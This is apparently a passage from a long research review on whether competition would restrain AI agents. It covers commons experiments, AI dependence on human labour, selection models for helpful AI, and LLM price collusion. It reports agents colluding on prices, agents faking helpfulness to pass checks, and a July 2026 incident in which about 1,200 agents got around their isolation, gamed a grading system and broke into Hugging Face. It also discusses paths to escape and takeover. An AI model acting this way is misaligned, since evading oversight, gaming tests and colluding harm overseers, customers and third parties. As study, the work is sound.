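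Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the AI agents drained the reserve. The researchers calculated that four self-interested users would preserve it if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90%, they would drain it much as the agents did. The agents may have been impatient, bad at planning or mistaken about how the reserve renewed itself, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

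Both experiments measure whether agents show restraint, but not whether selection favours it, because neither replaced careless agents with careful ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added selection in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for several games, including one with a shared resource that could be used up, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. A simulated population of 512 users then played in small or large groups, and users tended to copy the model and instruction that had earned other users more.

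In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with public-spirited instructions, and the population achieved 91% of the possible welfare, measured from the worst outcome to the best. In groups of 64, only 19% did, and welfare was 15%. However, the instructions did not perfectly predict behaviour. Gemini's selfish strategies did well in groups of four, while groups of 64 made up entirely of its public-spirited strategies achieved only half the possible welfare.

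Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups helped because some of them contained only public-spirited agents and earned more than the rest. If half the population is public-spirited, chance alone will produce about one such group in every 16 groups of four. For groups of 64, the odds are about one in 18 quintillion. The largest commons, such as the climate, have far more than 64 users. Restraint among microbes likewise depended on competition between separate groups.

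These users saw only how much their peers had earned. Real users might also stay loyal to a brand or refuse to use a selfish agent. The agents were anonymous, so nobody could identify and punish those that took too much.

### Making harm expensive

A fine for wrong answers reversed the result of the arithmetic market, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to use competition to restrain AI agents. But the researchers knew the correct answers and checked every answer the agents gave. If they had checked only one in five, an agent that was always wrong would have lost an average of 100 units a round in fines, exactly what it earned, and would usually have lasted much longer. Harm to outsiders (an externality) is harder to penalise this way, because someone other than the customer has to detect it and make the owner pay.

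Simple markets like these could overstate or understate how much competition favours bad behaviour. They leave out most of the courts, reputations and repeat customers that can make such behaviour expensive, but they also give agents few ways to avoid penalties. The agents in the arithmetic market could not tamper with their accounts or collude on prices, as some agents have done in other simulated markets, and they did not know that the fine existed. An agent that knew about it might get fewer answers wrong, or it might find a way to stop anyone from checking them.

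## Would depending on people stop AI agents from harming them?

If selection favours agents that look after their resource base, it protects people only while people are part of that base. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses are to people. Cities kept thousands of horses to pull carts and trams, but kept very few once motor vehicles became cheaper.

AI agents may also compete with people for resources. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that two-thirds of US data centres built since 2022 are in regions short of water. Disputes over water have broken out in Arizona, Spain and Singapore. An agent that carefully managed its own water supply could still leave people nearby without enough.

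### What AI systems still need people for

In late 2026, AI systems need people for almost all their physical upkeep. GLOBAÏA's map of the AI supply chain lists 394 sites, including mines, factories and offices. Among them are the quartz deposits of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and the Dutch town of Veldhoven, where all the machines that print the most advanced chips are built.

Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

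Data centres need electricians, pipefitters and welders. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shortage of these workers as a limit on AI's growth, alongside chips and power.

AI agents also depend on people legally. Courts do not treat an agent as a person, so it can't own a server or sue over a broken contract in its own name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent might get around part of this problem by earning enough to pay for its own computing and copying itself from one provider to another, so that no single company could easily shut it down. It would not depend on any particular owner, but it would still need people to run the data centres and power stations.

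An agent that needs people in general has little reason to spare any particular person. An ordinary cancer dies with its host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers whose cells pass from one animal to another, such as a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils. These cancers cannot live without hosts, yet they have outlived the animals they infected and evolved as separate lineages. An agent that could move between owners might likewise ruin one and continue with the next.

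### How long the dependence may last

*Self-sufficient AI*, by Cotra (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay running, such a population would have to maintain its power stations and data centres, probably with swarms of robots. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new data centres. AI that could do all this might still not qualify if it had not yet taken over the work. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the electricity might fail before the AI systems could build enough robots.

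Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks the chance within twenty years is less than 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, so better AI would make them much more useful. She also expects companies to train AI on the chip industry's unwritten knowledge, because automating that work would be profitable. Lee thinks that robot hands are still far worse than human ones and that robots cost too much to repair. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people to do the rest.

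Robot makers are building more robots. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Other counts range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 40,000 from China alone. The higher figure came from the head of a Chinese industry body, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). If annual output started at 44,000 and doubled every year, it would pass 10 million in about eight years. But *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) points out that the industry still has to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify producing so many.

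Reliability matters even more for robots that have to repair one another. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of other robots' work, including making the parts. The robots then spend a fifth of their working time on repairs. If a repair took more than 100 hours, the number of working robots would fall even if they did nothing but repairs.

Companies already have commercial reasons to automate repairs. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap cables and restart servers in data centres. In Microsoft's experiments, one robot arm moved tangled cables aside while another plugged in a transceiver, a part that sends and receives data. If companies put data centres in orbit, they would need robots to maintain them, according to *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick,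 2026). AI systems could therefore become much less dependent on people without anyone intending it.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that this dependence can decline in stages. An AI-run industry in space could get its bulk materials locally while still importing complex parts from Earth. It would benefit from cooperating with people for most of this transition, but would need them less and less.

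The number of people AI systems need therefore matters at least as much as whether they need any. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, which is at most about 1% of humanity. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and many others, so the true number could be much larger. But the guess suggests that AI agents could harm a great many people without losing the workers they depend on.

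Cotra also proposes watching for weaker milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. AI agents that needed only hundreds or thousands of people might be able to coerce or recruit them. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, since somebody has to be at each mine and telephone pole when a robot gets stuck.

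### When dependence favours helpful AI

Butler thought machines that depended on people would treat them kindly, not just let them survive. Lo and Zhao's model shows under what conditions selection would favour AI lineages that help people.

In each generation, some copies in a lineage use a share c of their resources to help people. The rest are selfish and use everything to multiply. Most generations are normal, but with probability p a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in its shared weights or a loss of power. Lo and Zhao illustrate how many copies one fault could affect with the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

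After a shock, copies leave successors only if they are restored. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people target their help. A lineage may also be able to restore some copies without human help, which is called self-restoration.

In the simplest case, people always target correctly and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share f of the copies are helpful, only that share can recover from a shock, while helping slows growth in normal generations. Leaving out terms that don't depend on f, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

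p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − c × f)

A small increase in f raises the first term at a rate of p / f and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − p) × c / (1 − c × f). These effects balance when

f = p / c

Suppose a shock hits in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. A lineage then grows fastest on average when 20% of its copies are helpful. It dies at the first shock if none are. If all of them are, it survives shocks well but grows about 5% more slowly per generation on average than it would at 20%.

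People make mistakes, and lineages may be able to restore some copies themselves. Let k be the lineage's self-restoration capacity divided by people's capacity to restore it. If s is above one-half and people offer no other rewards, selection favours a helpful share of

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × k/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Lo and Zhao call the second term leakage, because some human help reaches selfish copies. The third is substitution, because self-restoration replaces help that the lineage would otherwise have to earn. The table gives the favoured share when p is 2% and c is 10%.

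| Targeting accuracy (s) | No self-restoration | k = 5% | k = 10% | k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if people's targeting is perfect, selection favours giving no help once a lineage can restore itself with at least about a fifth of human capacity. If their targeting is less than about 86% accurate, selection favours giving no help even when the lineage depends on people completely.

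Making AI more reliable also weakens the incentive. If engineers cut the chance of a shock from 2% to 1%, the favoured share would fall from 20% to 10% in the simplest case. Customers want reliable AI, so the market would tend to weaken the incentive even if nobody wanted AI to be less helpful.

### Why general benefits don't count

AI could make people healthier and richer, and they could then build more chips and power stations. Butler's argument seems to imply that machines would therefore gain by treating people well. However, every lineage that uses the chips and electricity would share any such gain, including lineages that do nothing for people.

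Suppose helpful lineages spend 10% of their resources on people, and this doubles the resources available to all AI. Selfish lineages get the same doubling without spending anything on people. After 20 generations without a shock, the ratio of helpful to selfish agents falls to about 12% of its initial value. In Lo and Zhao's model, if people are equally likely to restore a helpful copy and a selfish one, selection favours giving no help at all, however much AI as a whole depends on people.

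Helping people would benefit an AI lineage if it could multiply only along with the particular people it served. Rainey notes that complex cells began as a union of separate microbes, which came to reproduce together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a proposal by Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people and AI might one day form such a union, with people providing energy and reproduction and AI handling information. Today's AI models don't spread this way, because a company can sell copies of a model to new customers whatever has happened to the earlier customers.

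People can also pay for help directly. In Lo and Zhao's model, they can give copies an extra reward in normal generations, worth a fraction B of a copy's usual resources. Helping pays for itself if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

and selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps. With perfect targeting and a cost of 10%, a reward of 10% is enough. Even a reward of 5% raises the favoured share from 20% to 40% if the lineage can't restore itself. So people may have much more influence as customers than as rescuers, because they can pay for help in every generation, not only after a shock.

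But customers usually pay for help that benefits themselves. If an agent serves its owner well but harms outsiders, the market may reward it for behaviour that would count as selfish in the model.

### How the incentive could disappear

A lineage can prepare for shocks by investing in its own repair robots and backup systems instead of helping people. Under perfect targeting, if helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, each unit of resources used to help people yields ten times as much restoration as it would if it all went to one unit of human-level capacity. If self-restoration gives a return of nine, people are the better investment and selection still favours a helpful share of 20%. If the return rises to eleven, selection favours a lineage that spends nothing on people.

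A modest improvement in robots could therefore remove the incentive to help altogether. In the model, people would see no gradual decline in the favoured share as the technology approached that point. Actual behaviour would take time to adjust to the new favoured share.

AI lineages can also outgrow people's ability to help them. Suppose a lineage's self-restoration capacity is 2% of what people can provide for each copy, so the favoured helpful share is about 18%. If the AI population grows tenfold while the number of technicians stays the same, each copy can expect only a tenth as much help. The lineage's self-restoration capacity is then 20% of what people can provide for each copy, and the favoured helpful share falls to 0.4%, even though the AI is no better at repairing itself.

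This dilution is more likely when people have to replace damaged hardware than when they fix software, because one software patch can restore every copy. It also lasts only if the AI population can keep growing without human help. To do so, the population may need to restore only a small fraction of its copies after a shock. Suppose a lineage grows by half in each normal generation and suffers a shock in one generation out of every 20. Nineteen normal generations multiply its numbers about 2,200 times, so it can keep growing over the long run if it can restore more than about one copy in 2,200 on its own after a shock.

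People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, but if it makes AI more helpful, everyone benefits, including people who don't check. Lo and Zhao find that selection among people therefore eliminates careful targeting. In the example with a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost, suppose that careful people never make mistakes and everyone else helps at random. Selection then favours some helpful AI only if careful people make more than 71% of the decisions, even when the AI can't restore itself.

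Targeting can survive if careful people get enough of the benefit themselves, but only once enough people do it. Real societies can support it before individuals find it worthwhile, by paying inspectors out of taxes or giving them a share of the fines, as the Swiss village of Törbel did when it policed its pasture. They can also change how carefully they check within a few years, whereas Lo and Zhao treat targeting as an inherited trait. Their result is therefore weak evidence that people will stop judging AI, though it is a good reason to build institutions for judging it.

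Stronger penalties don't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose people cut the growth of every copy they judge to be selfish, but misjudge 10% of copies. Helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, while faking helpfulness well enough to pass every check reduces it by 15%. Under a penalty of 30%, honest helpers do best. Under a penalty of 90%, fakers keep 85% of their potential growth, while honest helpers keep only about 82% because they are sometimes punished by mistake. If copies can also escape human control by giving up 20% of their growth, honest helpers do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. That range would widen if the tests were more accurate or if fooling them reduced growth more.

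### What complete dependence can guarantee

Selection may favour some helpfulness but still too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful copies increase human population growth and selfish ones reduce it. AI's influence grows as it becomes more numerous relative to people. If that influence can grow without limit, the required share of helpful copies is

harm per selfish copy / (benefit per helpful copy + harm per selfish copy)

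If a selfish copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, more than half of the copies must be helpful for them to do more good than harm overall. A share of 20% is enough only if a helpful copy does more than four times as much good as a selfish one does harm.

Complete dependence on people offers them some protection even when the helpful share is too small. If the number of people falls, they can restore fewer AI copies after shocks. The AI population then shrinks and does less harm, so people have a chance to recover. Lo and Zhao prove that an AI population that cannot restore itself cannot drive the human population to zero if people's ability to restore AI declines with their numbers and AI's influence on human population growth has an upper limit.

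In one simulation, the favoured helpful share was 20% and the required share was 32%. The AI population grew until the human population declined, and then the AI population collapsed for lack of repairs. The human population recovered, and so did the AI population.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because it rules out only a decline to zero, not one that kills almost everyone before the population recovers. The model also allows a population to recover from any fraction of its former size, however small. In reality, a famine or an epidemic could wipe out a human population that had become small enough, even if AI agents did it no further harm.

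An AI population that can restore enough of its own copies can keep growing while people die out. If the number of copies people can restore depends on how many people there are, helping people becomes more valuable to AI as the human population grows and less valuable as it shrinks, so either trend can reinforce itself.

The outcome can then depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran one version of their model with 1,000 random sequences of shocks. In 52% of them, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations, which led to lasting growth in the human population. In one such run, five shocks hit the AI during the first human generation, and these frequent failures gave people time to become more numerous. In a run where only one shock hit, the AI population grew too fast, and the human population declined towards zero.

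### How often the conditions hold

Nobody knows the real values of the model's parameters, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations for each of several scenarios. In the baseline scenario, the chance of a shock ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the cost of helping from 2% to 50%, and the required helpful share from 10% to 90%. The lineages could not restore themselves, and people offered no rewards in normal generations.

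The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of combinations. The table shows how that figure changed in other scenarios.

| Scenario | Combinations with enough helpful AI |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| Lower required share (2–20%) | 5.5% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| Rewards of 5% | 10.7% |
| More frequent shocks (1–10%) | 11.9% |
| Cheaper help (0.5–5% of resources) | 20.1% |
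| Rewards of 20% | 36.4% |
| All four easier ranges together, without rewards | 99.7% |

Lo and Zhao warn that these figures are not forecasts. A figure of 2.4% means that 2.4% of the combinations they chose to sample met the condition, not that people have a 2.4% chance of surviving. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain, because nobody has a record of failures that would wipe out an AI lineage if people didn't restore it.

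The comparisons are still useful. No single improvement made the condition hold in most combinations, but all four together made it hold in almost all of them. Rewards of 20% made it hold more often than any one of the four improvements did. Self-restoration made things much worse. When it was just 10% of human capacity, selection favoured no help at all in 95% of the baseline combinations.

### Where the model may mislead

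The model probably understates how much AI depends on people today. It assumes that AI lineages can keep growing at the usual rate in normal generations even if people are dying out. But a collapse of the human population would soon stop chip production, power stations and repairs. The results in which AI outlives people therefore assume something close to Cotra's self-sufficient population, which doesn't exist yet.

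That makes extinction less likely in the near term, but it doesn't give any one lineage more reason to be helpful. Chip factories supply whoever can pay, so lineages still share the benefit of keeping them open.

The model also assumes that people decide separately whether to restore each copy, but a developer often decides about a whole AI model at once. If people restored a lineage only when at least 90% of its copies were helpful, a fully dependent lineage would have to meet that standard or die at the next shock. That standard is much stricter than the 20% in the earlier example. But with the same chance of a shock and the same disadvantage from helping, meeting it stops being worthwhile once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 1% of people's.

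The main model also assumes that copies act independently. If they all act together, selection usually favours either complete helpfulness or none. The value of p/c depends on what counts as a generation, because both p and c are amounts per generation.

People may also come to depend on AI. Lo and Zhao separately model people who can either rely on AI or keep the skills to manage without it. Suppose keeping those skills leaves people 30% worse off in normal times, and AI fails badly in 6% of human generations. Selection then favours people who keep the skills only 20% of the time. Societies could choose to keep more, as they keep fire brigades between fires. If they don't, they may lose the ability to restore AI systems or withhold that help, even while AI still depends on it.

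Perhaps the most important omission from Lo and Zhao's model is foresight. The model includes how copies behave but not their goals, so a copy that helps people because it cares about them counts the same as one that helps them only until better robots are available. A misaligned AI agent that understood its dependence on people would have a reason to keep them alive and avoid alarming them, but also a reason to end the dependence.

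Cotra points out that AI agents could manipulate or coerce some people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. They might take control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them. But they would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. An agent that tried to take over before then would probably still take steps towards self-sufficiency, and Cotra suggests watching for those steps.

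## Could AI agents cooperate closely enough to escape competition?

An AI agent that wanted to end its dependence on people would find that easier with help from other agents, and this cooperation could also weaken competition. Competition restrains an agent because its rivals gain by taking its customers, exposing its misconduct or driving it off a resource it overuses. Partners have less reason to do these things and might even rescue an agent from bankruptcy.

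AI agents might cooperate because they are copies of one model and share its aims. Different systems might also collude, or even merge, because they would gain more that way than by competing.

### Copies of one model

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why selection can favour animals that make sacrifices for their relatives. A gene for helping tends to spread if

r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the extra chance, compared with a random member of the population, that the recipient carries the same gene. For full siblings r is one-half, so a sacrifice that costs one offspring has to give a sibling more than two. Two copies of an AI model have identical weights, which suggests an r of 1. Helping then pays whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

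Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to software in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). An emulation is a program that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Just as a worker bee dies defending its hive, an emulation might accept deletion if its copies carried on with its aims. He thought such groups could be more likely to override human values, but could also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

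However, identical weights don't guarantee shared aims. When two copies of a chess program play each other, they run the same code, but each plays to win. Two copies of a language model could work for rival firms, each instructed to win the same contract.

Selection can also act on any differences between copies. In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, every agent ran the same model, so selection acted only on differences in their prompts.

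Hamilton's rule describes which behaviors tend to spread over many generations. AI models have not had many generations in which helping their own copies affected which models people kept, so any tendency of today's models to help their copies probably comes from training.

Competition among relatives can also cancel the benefit of helping them. If a data centre has room for 1,000 agents and copies of one model fill it, helping one copy multiply only displaces other copies. Lo and Zhao relate this effect to their finding that benefits shared by every AI lineage give none of them an advantage.

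Copies may also diverge as they gather different memories or go through further training. Suppose r, the weight one copy gives to another's aims, starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each round of separate training. A sacrifice that benefits another copy three times as much as it harms the giver stops being worthwhile after 11 rounds. One that benefits the other copy a hundred times as much remains worthwhile for 43. Copies could therefore keep doing favours that help the recipient a lot and harm the giver little, long after they stopped making less efficient sacrifices. A lineage could delete copies that had diverged and restart from a saved version, but the copies would have to accept this or somebody would have to force it on them.

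### Keeping prices high together

Agents with different aims can still stop competing if they benefit from doing so. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one undercut the others, they punished it by lowering their prices for a while, and then prices gradually rose again.

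In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether GPT-4 agents would collude when setting prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they described it as the first experiment on autonomous collusion by language-model sellers. They instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not instruct them to collude. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price and expressed concern about price wars in their written plans. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how much the agents colluded.

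A market used by Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, shows why sellers may resist the temptation to undercut. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If they compete, they charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per period. If they price as a monopoly would, they charge 2.05 and each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, an immediate gain of 0.14. But if the others then return to competitive prices for good, the firm loses 0.12 in every later period. Undercutting is a mistake if

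0.12 × β / (1 − β) > 0.14

where β is the weight the firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. That is true whenever β is above about 0.54. Patience therefore helps sellers to collude, which is awkward because Blume and Easley found that markets can select for patience.

Sellers with identical weights can evidently fail to collude. Lee had cheap language models run the four firms for 200 periods. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms, and four copies of a Gemini model from Google earned 72%. Four copies of a DeepSeek model earned only 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano earned none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

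Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion, though two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. In the mixed markets, Gemini did the most to push prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less. If firms switched to whichever model earned the most, more would use DeepSeek and fewer would use Gemini, and a market with only DeepSeek sellers colludes much less. Selection could therefore undo some collusion, much as cheating bacteria destroyed the cooperation they depended on.

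*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested other differences between sellers, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents were told to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
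| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion in this market mostly broke down with more sellers, as economists would expect. But Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers colluded successfully in groups of four, so the number of sellers at which collusion fails seems to depend on the model and the market.

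Whether agents cooperate also depends on how firms set them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period, even if all customers bought from the cheapest seller. Agents that worked from a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

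Trying to make agents more profitable can make their collusion more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions shared by two competing AI sellers. After three rounds, total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, and the sellers carried their collusion over to new markets. The rewritten instructions included advice to keep price differences stable and avoid ties. Tian had forbidden the model from using the instructions to pass secrets between the sellers.

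Researchers disagree about whether telling agents not to collude is enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a ban in the agents' instructions with enforcement by an outside system, and Lee reports that only the enforcement reduced collusion. But Keppo and colleagues found that agents running GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions not to collude.

Lee cites evidence from real markets too. A study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

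Price collusion reduces competition but doesn't end it, because the sellers still compete for customers and a newcomer can undercut them all. AI developers have good reason to supply newcomers, since each developer profits by winning customers from rival models. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) suggests that more capable agents may learn to detect and adapt to such defections. That might help a cartel punish a newcomer, but doing so would also cost its members money.

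### Cooperation among 1,200 agents

The best evidence about large groups probably comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the break-in. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

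Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to get a passing grade anyway. They divided up the work and passed on their notes before their computing budgets ran out. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. METR noticed no free-riding and found that agents rarely made explicit trades.

This is weaker evidence of shared aims than it first appears, though it may look like Hamilton's rule at work. Each agent had its own task to pass, so one agent's success didn't require another's failure. They also had a common problem, so an agent that helped the group often helped itself. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. By that classification, 97 sought access to the grading system or information about it, and 21 gave reasons such as helping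 their peers.

The agents that made sacrifices also often had little to lose. Several believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." When c is close to zero, Hamilton's rule favours helping even a distant relative. Another agent prepared a risky experiment for the group but removed it after deciding that the danger to its own task was too great.

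Training could also explain much of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, and Brennan and colleagues caution that the findings do not establish this. The incident is good evidence that many copies can cooperate, but it can't show that they would keep doing so if they had to compete for survival.

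Many agents recognised that the break-in was outside their task, yet more than 90% of those already using the message board joined in. METR found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and one vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher. METR found no agent that tried to alert people, although rivals might have gained by reporting one another.

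The agents also had trouble coordinating. They sometimes interfered with each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who had sent a message. Even then, one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The group also spent enormous effort getting around a check that OpenAI was not using. Copies that reason alike may make the same mistakes, which would limit what they gain by consulting one another.

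Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, so the group did not break up through defection.

METR left much of its analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. METR noticed no cases of these agents lying but could not rule it out. Anyone who had AI agents police copies of themselves would face the same problem.

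### Agreements, mergers and the singleton

AI systems with conflicting aims could still gain by making a deal. Suppose two systems could fight over 100 units of computing power. The fight would destroy 30 units, and the stronger system has a 60% chance of winning the rest. On average, the stronger system would end up with 42 units and the weaker one with 28. Both would do better by splitting the 100 units 58 to 42. They could also merge by building a successor that gave weight to both systems' aims.

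But the weaker system has little reason to accept the split if the stronger one can use its 58 units to grow and then seize the rest. People deal with this problem through courts and reputations. AI systems might try to prove their intentions by letting each other inspect their weights, but Keppo and colleagues point out that even the best current methods can't fully explain how a language model turns inputs into outputs. A system could also show its partner one set of weights and run another. Building a joint successor wouldn't solve the problem, since each side would have to check the successor for hidden loyalties.

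Developers are another obstacle. They control the weights and most of the computers that two AI systems would need in order to merge, and they can train new rivals that aren't part of the agreement. A lasting agreement among today's models would have to bind future models or stop people from building them.

If a group overcame all these obstacles, it might become a singleton. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in this sense, a world government could be a singleton as well as a lone AI, if it could prevent threats to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton would end selection at the top level, though it could still ruin its power supply and collapse.

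Selection could continue inside the singleton. An animal's cells share nearly all their genes, but a mutant cell that multiplies faster can still become a cancer. A singleton of billions of copies would similarly have to stop variants from copying themselves at the expense of the rest.

If AI agents cooperate without forming a singleton, competition shifts from individual agents to groups of them. Thousands of competing superorganisms might undergo the kind of group selection that has favoured restraint in some microbes. With only three or four, selection would have little variety to act on, and one failure could do enormous damage.

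### When a whole lineage acts as one

Close cooperation within a lineage can also change whether selection favours helping people. In Lo and Zhao's main model, each copy acts independently, so a lineage can hedge by having only some of its copies help people. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% penalty for helping, the best share of helpers was 20%.

Now suppose that all the copies act together, so that in each generation either all of them help or none do. Let H be the lineage's average growth rate if its copies always help, and S its growth rate if they never do. If they help in a share f of generations, the lineage grows at

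f × H + (1 − f) × S

This is a weighted average of H and S, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The lineage no longer benefits from hedging, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none, unless H and S are equal.

Full helpfulness is also harder to sustain than a mixture. Let p be the chance of a shock, c the cost of helping, and k the lineage's capacity to restore itself as a share of people's capacity. If people always target their help correctly and offer no other rewards, full helpfulness wins when

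p × ln((1 + k) / k) > −(1 − p) × ln(1 − c)

The left side is what the lineage gains from human help after shocks, and the right side is what it loses by helping in normal generations. With the same numbers as before, the right side is 0.103. If k is 0.5%, the left side is 0.106, so selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. If k is 1%, the left side falls to 0.092, and selection favours a lineage in which no copy helps. If the copies were independent, selection would still favour a helpful share of about 19% at k = 1%, and that share would not reach zero until k was about 20%.

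Coordination also makes people's mistakes matter more. If a closely coordinated lineage cannot restore itself at all, people must target their help correctly more than 99.4% of the time for full helpfulness to win. For independent copies, selection favours some help as long as accuracy is above about 86%. A closely coordinated lineage could therefore be very helpful while it depended completely on people who judged it accurately, but lose the incentive to help once it became very slightly better at repairing itself.

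### Cooperation can also protect a shared resource

Agents that cooperate closely would count damage to one another as their own, which could stop them from overusing shared resources. In the earlier example of ten herders, a herder who chose not to add a cow gave up a gain of 0.7 and spared the other nine a combined loss of 2.7, so Hamilton's rule favors holding back if r is above 0.26. Siblings would hold back, but first cousins, with an r of one-eighth, would not. Copies with the same aims would be far above the threshold, so they would hold back too.

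Price collusion can also conserve a resource, even though it harms customers. In Lee's market, about 98% of customers buy something when the four firms compete, but only 76% do when the firms charge the monopoly price. If the firms were selling fish from a shared lake, colluding would reduce their catch by about 22%.

However, agents that act like a single owner may also have a single owner's reasons to use up a resource, as Clark's whaling company did. Cooperation also makes agents more capable. METR judged that the agents in the July incident together reached goals that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A group like that could protect a resource it wanted to keep, or overcome the people protecting one it wanted to use up.

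## Could a misaligned AI gather resources faster than its rivals?

An AI agent that gained money and computers faster than all its rivals would be winning the competition that was supposed to limit it. If it outgrew them, it wouldn't need to make deals with them. It might earn these resources by selling its work, be given control of them by their owners, or steal them.

### How long it takes to outgrow an economy

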